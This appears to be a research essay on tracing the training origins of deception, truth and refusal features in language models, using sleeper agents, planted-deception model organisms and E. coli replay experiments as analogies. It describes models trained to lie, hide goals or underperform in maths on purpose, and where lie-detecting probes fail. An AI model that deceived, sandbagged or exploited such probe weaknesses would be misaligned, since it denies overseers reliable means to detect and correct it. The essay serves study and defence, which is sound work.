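The closest evidence for an inherited deception feature comes from sleeper agents, models that researchers train to behave normally until a trigger appears. Tsatsos recounts a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who detected the trigger with a direction computed from two contrasting prompts. Such directions carried over between sleeper agents with different hidden goals if they shared a base model, but not between different base models.

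Inheritance would explain this pattern, but so would the siblings' shared axes, even if each round of training had created the direction separately. Extracting the direction from the parent, as Nadaf did for the persona subspace, would help distinguish these explanations.

If a deception probe fails to transfer between different base models, that doesn't show that they represent deception differently, because the axes of their activation spaces don't match. *Rift* (2026) avoids this problem by describing each activation by its cosine similarities to the same model's activations on 48 neutral prompts, using the same prompts for every model. With this description, a deception probe transferred between model families, and from lies told in role-play to lies told in a bluffing game. A control for answer length gave mixed results across families, so the probe may have partly detected length. But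 if deception probes transfer between unrelated models, successful transfer between related models is weak evidence of inheritance.

Similarity between models may not predict transfer well either. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman (2026) moved probes for safety and truthfulness between models using unlabelled text, and found that better alignment of the models' representations did not mean better transfer.

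None of these studies fits a deception probe on a base model and applies it unchanged to the chat model made from it. Frozen probes for harmful requests worked when moved from base to chat models in the four families that Tsatsos tested, but this does not establish that deception probes would. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits a truth probe on an unmodified model and then applies it to fine-tuned descendants, which is a suitable design. A similar test with a separate probe for each of the four characters would show which of them survive post-training.

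### Models with planted deception

Researchers also plant deceptive behaviour in models, which they then call model organisms. Because they know which round of training introduced the behaviour, they can check whether a tracing method identifies that round.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They therefore made 13 of their own from two versions of Qwen. For each, they wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, such as secretly assuming that the user is female or underperforming in maths. They collected the model's reasoning and answers under this prompt, had another model make small edits for consistency, and fine-tuned the original model on the edited versions without the system prompt.

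The researchers verified the beliefs mainly from the models' reasoning and removed responses in which it showed no clear sign of the belief. They also gave some of the organisms tasks that required the belief only indirectly, to see whether it went beyond the training examples. For example, the organisms with a secret about gender had to translate sentences whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. These organisms followed the planted belief in 60% of cases on average in the older Qwen version and 78% in the newer one.

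The lie detectors did much worse on planted lies than on lies that a prompt had asked for. The table gives median balanced accuracy.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Planted lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the organisms' reasoning reached 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected for reasoning that revealed the belief.

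The probe on the answer seems to fail on this style of lie however the lie arises, since it was also near chance when the unmodified model merely followed the system prompt about the user's gender. Its failure on planted lies is therefore probably not mainly due to planting changing how the model represents lying. The "did you lie?" probe did well in the system prompt test (0.85), which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. The threshold is also part of the problem. The AUC of the probe on the answer fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still tended to rank lies above honest answers.

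Cooney and colleagues retrained their detectors for every organism, so these figures don't show whether a parent's probe works in its child. The same is true of *Telling FIBS* (2026), which trained probes on each of eight organisms with hidden goals. Its main probe had a median AUC of 0.91, no better than asking the organisms whether they had been truthful. All four types of probe did worst on an organism that underperforms in maths, with AUCs of 0.60 to 0.64.

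To score a tracing method, a researcher could plant a behaviour on one branch of a small family of models, fine-tune the descendants on harmless data, and give the models to a colleague without saying which branch it was. With eight branches, a random guess would be right one time in eight. Families with nothing planted would show how often the method reports an origin that doesn't exist. Planting the same behaviour separately in two siblings would test whether the method can recognise two origins. The known date applies only to the behaviour, which may rely on older features, so it would not be an error for the method to find that a planted lie uses a truth direction from the base model.

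A good score might not carry over to deception that arises in ordinary training. Cooney and colleagues point out that their model organisms learned from answers given under a system prompt, so they probably still resemble prompted models. Jayabahu's reward-trained models are somewhat closer to the ordinary case because they learned to lie without example answers, but their training explicitly rewarded lying. Jayabahu found an apparent difference between reward-trained and instructed deception, but it did not recur in matched pairs from other model families.

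### What the checkpoints show

The evidence from pretraining checkpoints is thin and mostly concerns truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Representing whether a passage is true therefore helps a model predict what follows, so pretraining could produce a truth direction without any deception.

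They tested 15 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B on sets of four factual statements in which the context was either all true or all false. The table gives some of the results. The probe is meant to distinguish true contexts from false ones.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 |
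| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The truth signal grew gradually along with the model's knowledge, so it has no clear starting point. The measurements are also noisy. The random network scored well below chance, and the AUC dropped from 0.835 to 0.783 between steps 120,000 and 130,000 before recovering.

Behaviour can fluctuate much more. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, asked OLMo 3 32B to solve sums after showing it worked examples that suggested a misleading pattern. Its accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Models also switched between following what is true and what only sounds true, although their scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable. A researcher who tested only the middle checkpoint would wrongly record the ability as absent, so each apparent gain or loss needs checking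 in neighbouring checkpoints.

Researchers have traced a related behaviour, sycophancy, further. Sycophancy is the tendency to give in to a user's opinion. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) found that some models already gave in often during pretraining, but on different questions from the final model. On a scale where 1 means the final model's pattern, no pretraining checkpoint in three lineages scored above 0.15. The pattern formed in post-training. If deception developed in this way, researchers could learn little about the origin of the final behaviour from how often an early checkpoint deceives. A study of deception could copy the sampling plan of *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which sampled 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and 15 of Apertus 8B.

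For now, a researcher could mark one character on the Llama 3.1 8B tree with reasonable confidence, a direction that separates true from false statements. It is present in the base model and in both post-trained models that Du and colleagues tested. Lying on instruction has been measured here only in finished assistants, so its state in their base models should stay "unknown". The same applies to misleading for a purpose, except in families where someone deliberately introduced it.

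## Testing a claimed origin by experiment

The most direct way to test where a feature came from is to retrain the network without the suspected cause. Biologists can rarely do anything similar, because natural history happened only once. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the tape of life from some point in the past to see whether the same living world would result, and regretted that nobody could do it. Developers who save checkpoints can run this kind of experiment on a network, because each checkpoint is an exact copy of an ancestor that they can train again on the same or different data.

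Most of the interventions described so far tested what a feature does. For instance, Nadaf removed a persona subspace and showed that misalignment depended on it, but did not show which training data had produced it.

### Replaying evolution in bacteria

Biologists have since run Gould's experiment on a small scale, mostly with microbes. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) describes three designs. In a parallel replay, identical populations evolve side by side under the same conditions, which is like training one model with several random seeds. In an analytic replay, researchers revive frozen samples from several points in a population's past and let each evolve again, which corresponds to restarting training from several checkpoints. In a historical difference experiment, populations first evolve apart and then move to a common environment, as when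 different base models receive the same post-training.

The best-known analytic replay comes from an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with 12 identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. The populations grow in a medium with a little glucose and plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. The laboratory freezes a sample of each population every 500 generations and can revive it later.

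One population had begun to use the citrate by generation 31,500, but none of the other 11 had after 65,000 generations. A single, extremely rare mutation could have produced the trait at any time. Or the trait might have needed earlier mutations and become more likely once those were in place. To find out which, the researchers revived bacteria from many generations of that population and let them evolve again. The p-values below are from tests of the hypothesis that bacteria from every generation were equally likely to evolve the trait.

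| Replay | Cultures | Evolved the trait | Earliest successful ancestor | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions, about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 | Generation 30,500 | 0.0085 |
| Citrate plates, 59 days | 340 | 5 | Generation 32,000 | 0.0007 |
| Citrate plates, 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | Generation 20,000 | 0.08 |

None of the 852 cultures founded from generations before 20,000 evolved the trait. Together, the three replays strongly support the second explanation (p < 0.0001), although the largest was inconclusive by itself. Since the trait appeared in only 17 of 3,212 cultures, a smaller study could easily have missed the pattern.

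### When a trait becomes likely and when it appears

*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) divides the history of the trait into three stages. Potentiation makes the trait more likely, actualization is its first weak appearance, and refinement makes it strong. Actualization happened when a DNA duplication placed a citrate transporter gene next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. Refinement had occurred by about generation 33,000. The replays suggest that potentiation had begun by generation 20,000, more than 10,000 generations before the trait was visible.

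Leon and colleagues then inserted the actualizing mutation into bacteria from different points in the population's history. The mutation seemed slightly useful even in the original ancestor, where it raised fitness by about 1%, close to the smallest effect they could measure. In the genetic background where the trait had evolved, the gain was 2.4%. But in 11 of 23 other strains the mutation was harmful, and in five of those it reduced fitness by more than 20%.

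They propose that competition blocked the trait at first, because bacteria with better mutations for using glucose displaced any that had begun to use citrate. Later mutations made the first step towards citrate use harmful, and still later ones made it useful again. By then the population was adapting more slowly, so a weak citrate user could survive long enough to improve.

Similarly, a feature in a network could become more likely because something stopped suppressing it, rather than because training had built a missing part. The result of a replay also depends on its conditions. Blount and colleagues mention a later study that obtained new citrate users through prolonged, intense selection for the trait. A checkpoint that never develops refusal in ordinary pretraining might do so quickly when trained on refusals, so anyone claiming that a feature was "likely" from some checkpoint should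 state what training followed.

### Restarting a training run

To apply this design to a language model, a researcher would choose several checkpoints and continue training from each under two conditions, one with the suspected data and one with neutral text in its place. Each combination of checkpoint and condition needs several seeds, which mainly determine the order of the data because the checkpoint already fixes the starting weights. The researcher would then count how many of the resulting models have the feature, using a definition chosen in advance.

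The condition without the suspected data matters most. A model trained on thousands of refusals will probably learn to refuse from almost any checkpoint, whereas citrate use was so rare that an increase in its frequency was informative. Training without those refusals shows whether earlier training had already made the feature likely.

In an invented example, a general feature for harmful requests first becomes visible at step 80,000 of pretraining. The researcher suspects it came from online arguments about dangerous requests, which occur throughout the training text. The researcher trains all the restarted models to the end of the run.

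| Restart from step | Models with the feature, arguments kept | Models with the feature, arguments removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 40,000 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 60,000 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 80,000 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The model had seen enough of the arguments by step 40,000, but not by step 20,000, to develop the feature without seeing any more of them. The feature therefore became likely between those steps, at least 40,000 steps before it was visible. Someone who had only inspected the checkpoints would probably have looked for its cause in the text just before step 80,000.

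If the feature appeared in every run without the arguments, even one started from step 0, the arguments would be unnecessary for the feature to form. If it appeared only in runs that kept the arguments and started from step 40,000 or later, earlier training must have prepared the network to learn from them.

Restarting training from a later point leaves less time to train on the suspected data, so the effect of timing can't be separated from the effect of quantity. The researcher can give every run the same total amount, but the data is then more concentrated in the later runs. The learning rate also usually falls during training, so the same text may change the network less near the end. The neutral text that replaces the suspected data should resemble it in length and format, or the replacement itself could cause the difference between conditions. Planting a behaviour at a known stage,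 as researchers have done with deception, would let them test the whole procedure.

### What fifty runs can detect

Five restart points, two data conditions and five seeds make 50 runs. At each restart point, Fisher's exact test can compare the two conditions. If *a* of the five models have the feature in one condition and *b* of the five in the other, the probability of that split when the condition makes no difference is

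P = C(5, a) × C(5, b) / C(10, a + b)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the total number of models with the feature is taken as given. For 0 of 5 against 5 of 5, this is 1/252. The opposite result would be equally extreme, so the two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. For 2 of 5 against 5 of 5, the probability is 10/120 and the p-value is 0.17.

A result of 1 of 5 against 5 of 5 gives p = 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. But testing at five restart points gives five chances of a false alarm, and a simple correction for this lowers the threshold to 0.01. Only a result of 0 of 5 against 5 of 5 would then be significant. Suppose the suspected data raises the true frequency of the feature from 40% to 100%. The experiment would detect this at a given restart point only if all five models trained without the data lacked the feature, which has a probability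 of 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

Using ten seeds would double the number of runs to 100, and a result of 4 of 10 against 10 of 10 would give p = 0.011. Measuring the feature's strength, instead of recording it as present or absent, would improve the test without more runs. If all five models in one condition score higher than all five in the other, an exact rank test gives p = 0.008, even if every model has the feature to some degree.

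The computing time needed depends mainly on the stage of training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours to pretrain each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models. Fifty runs, split evenly among restarts at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of pretraining, would take about 600,000 GPU-hours. Supervised fine-tuning in the same study used about 4 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for the base model. If computing time is proportional to the number of tokens, 50 runs restarted at the same percentages of fine-tuning would take about 4,400 GPU-hours. Refusal is therefore a good feature to start with, since much of its mechanism seems to form in post-training.

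The binary search used to date a feature among saved checkpoints would also reduce the number of runs needed here, but only if the feature never becomes less likely over time, which was not true of citrate use.

### Experiments that changed the pretraining data

The closest published match to the restart design is *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026). They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. The safety data included harmful texts rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. Before the safety data was introduced, the models saw only text classed as safe.

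With ordinary sampling, the base models that started on the safety data after 20% or 60% of training were the least likely to continue harmful prompts, and those that never saw it were the most likely. Yet linear probes separated safe from harmful text best in models that had the safety data from the start, especially when tags marked the harmful passages. The models trained with tags had learned to predict them, which may explain much of the separation in their last layer. The best time to introduce the safety data therefore differed for representing harm clearly and for behaving safely, which is another reason to trace the two as separate characters.

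The models that started earlier also saw more safety data. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that safety did not increase steadily with the amount of this data, so timing probably matters too. Their error bars for behaviour come from sampling answers repeatedly, not from repeating the pretraining. The difference between starting at 20% and at 60% could therefore be partly chance.

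Tice and colleagues pretrained four models on text that differed in its content about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well. The researchers then gave the models scenarios about deception, power-seeking and similar topics, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned option.

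| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had an effect even in scenarios they did not cover, while those about misaligned AI had a smaller effect that was limited to the scenarios they covered.

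All four models then had the same post-training, which makes this a historical difference experiment. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about aligned AI, so identical post-training had not erased the difference. But the model whose pretraining included text about misaligned AI now did better than the one with ordinary pretraining, although it had done worse before post-training. The effect of pretraining data on a base model may therefore be a poor predictor of its effect on the assistant.

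Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining changed the base models more than adding ten times as many throughout. After post-training, misalignment was 13.2% when the documents about aligned AI were included throughout, and 15.2% when they were included only in the final 1% of base-model training.

Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition, and their error bars show variation across prompt wordings. They also measured the models' choices rather than internal features, so it is unclear whether the documents created a feature or changed how the model used an existing one. Their models are public, so other researchers could investigate this. The models trained on the documents late would be easiest to compare with the ordinary model, because they share a pretraining checkpoint with it and frozen probes should transfer between them.

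A third experiment suggests a way to tell whether a trait is absent or only suppressed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without text on hazardous topics in biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the missing knowledge, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added in post-training. Rapid relearning suggests that the knowledge was still in the network.

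The same test could help with refusal. If an ancestor appears to lack the feature, a researcher could fine-tune it briefly on refusals and compare its learning speed with that of a model whose pretraining data contained no refusals. If the ancestor learns faster, that would suggest it already had part of the mechanism. However, the evidence from O'Brien and colleagues concerns knowledge, and a model could quickly learn to refuse simply because refusal is easy to learn.

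### Finding the data to test

A restart experiment needs a suspect, and training-data attribution can help to find one. These methods estimate how a model would differ if a particular example had been missing from its training data, without training it again. A common approach, called influence functions, approximates the change in a measured behaviour f as

Δf ≈ (1/n) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the removed example, n is the number of training examples, and L(z) is the model's loss on z. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. If f is the log-probability of a refusal, a large negative value means that the example made refusal more likely. A researcher could also let f be the strength of a feature.

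Tice and colleagues cite several studies that use attribution to connect misaligned behaviour with particular training examples. They suggest that attribution could also identify the pretraining data that most affects the finished model's alignment. But influence functions use gradients from one set of weights, usually the final one, so they may miss text that mattered early in training, when the network was very different. Their rankings are best treated as lists of candidates for a restart experiment.

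Scoring examples one at a time can also miss effects that need several kinds of data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a set of training data can have little effect alone but change a model's behaviour when combined with other data that is harmless by itself. In such cases, neither set alone is the origin of the behaviour.

The usual two-condition experiment would give contradictory answers in such a case. If a researcher removed the first set from the full data, the behaviour would disappear, and they might call that set the origin. Removing the second set would lead them to the same conclusion about the second. Adding either set alone to neutral text would suggest that it had no effect.

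To avoid this, an experiment needs four conditions: neither set, only A, only B, and both. If y is the frequency of the feature in each condition, the joint effect is

J = y(both) − y(A) − y(B) + y(neither)

If the feature appears in 80% of the models trained on both sets and in none of the others, J is 0.8 and the whole effect depends on combining the two sets. With five restart points and five seeds for each, the four conditions require 100 runs.

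Refusal could have a joint origin of this kind, in which the model learns to detect harm during pretraining and to link that detection to refusal during post-training. Neither stage alone would then be the origin, but each would have made an identifiable contribution. Clarke and colleagues combined their data within one round of training, so they did not test whether such effects extend across stages.

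### Models available for these experiments

Few public model collections have both many checkpoints and repeated runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 pretraining runs to the Pythia family, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. Training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. This is mildly reassuring for studies with one run per condition, but a particular feature could vary between runs even if overall performance does not.

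| Models | What they offer | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| *PolyPythias* | Ten seeds at each of five sizes, with different data orders | Post-training, and models large enough for realistic deception |
| OLMo | Checkpoints from pretraining and from the stages of post-training | Apparently, many repeated runs at the larger sizes |
| Apertus 8B | Pretraining checkpoints from another recent family | Apparently, repeated runs |
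| Models of Tice and colleagues | Different text about AI, the same architecture, and versions with post-training | Repeated pretraining runs |
| Models of O'Brien and colleagues | Pretraining with and without one subject | Assistant training, and any deliberate change to text about refusal or deception |

For refusal, the most practical choice is probably to use an OLMo base model and restart its post-training for each repeated run. To continue a run exactly, the researcher needs the weights, the state of the optimiser, which keeps running averages of past gradients, and the order of the remaining data. If the optimiser state and data order are missing, the researcher can use a control run that continues on the original data to measure how much the restart itself disturbs the model.

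### A checklist for claims about origin

The following questions apply to any claim that a feature arose in a particular model or at a particular stage of training.

| Item | Question |
|---|---|
| Tree | Does evidence other than the feature itself establish what descends from what, including any merging or distillation? |
| Character | Did the researcher fix the layer, token position, measure and threshold before looking at the history? |
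| Ancestor | Did anyone measure the ancestor directly? If not, do the descendants differ enough in their training to be informative? |
| Independent comparison | What happens in models with separate pretraining, and in siblings whose later training was different? |
| Null | What result does the method give for untrained networks, unrelated features and a second analysis of the same model? |
| Intervention | Does removing the suspected data from training prevent the feature, and does adding it produce the feature? |
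| Uncertainty | How many training runs support the claim, and would another reasonable threshold move the origin? |

Weng, He and colleagues claim that post-training builds or strengthens the route from harm detection to refusal. The claim does well on the tree, the ancestor and the independent comparison, but their interventions changed finished networks and not the training data. The missing experiment is to fine-tune one of those base models several times on the same conversations, either keeping the refusals or replacing them with ordinary answers to harmless questions, and then measure the route in each resulting model.
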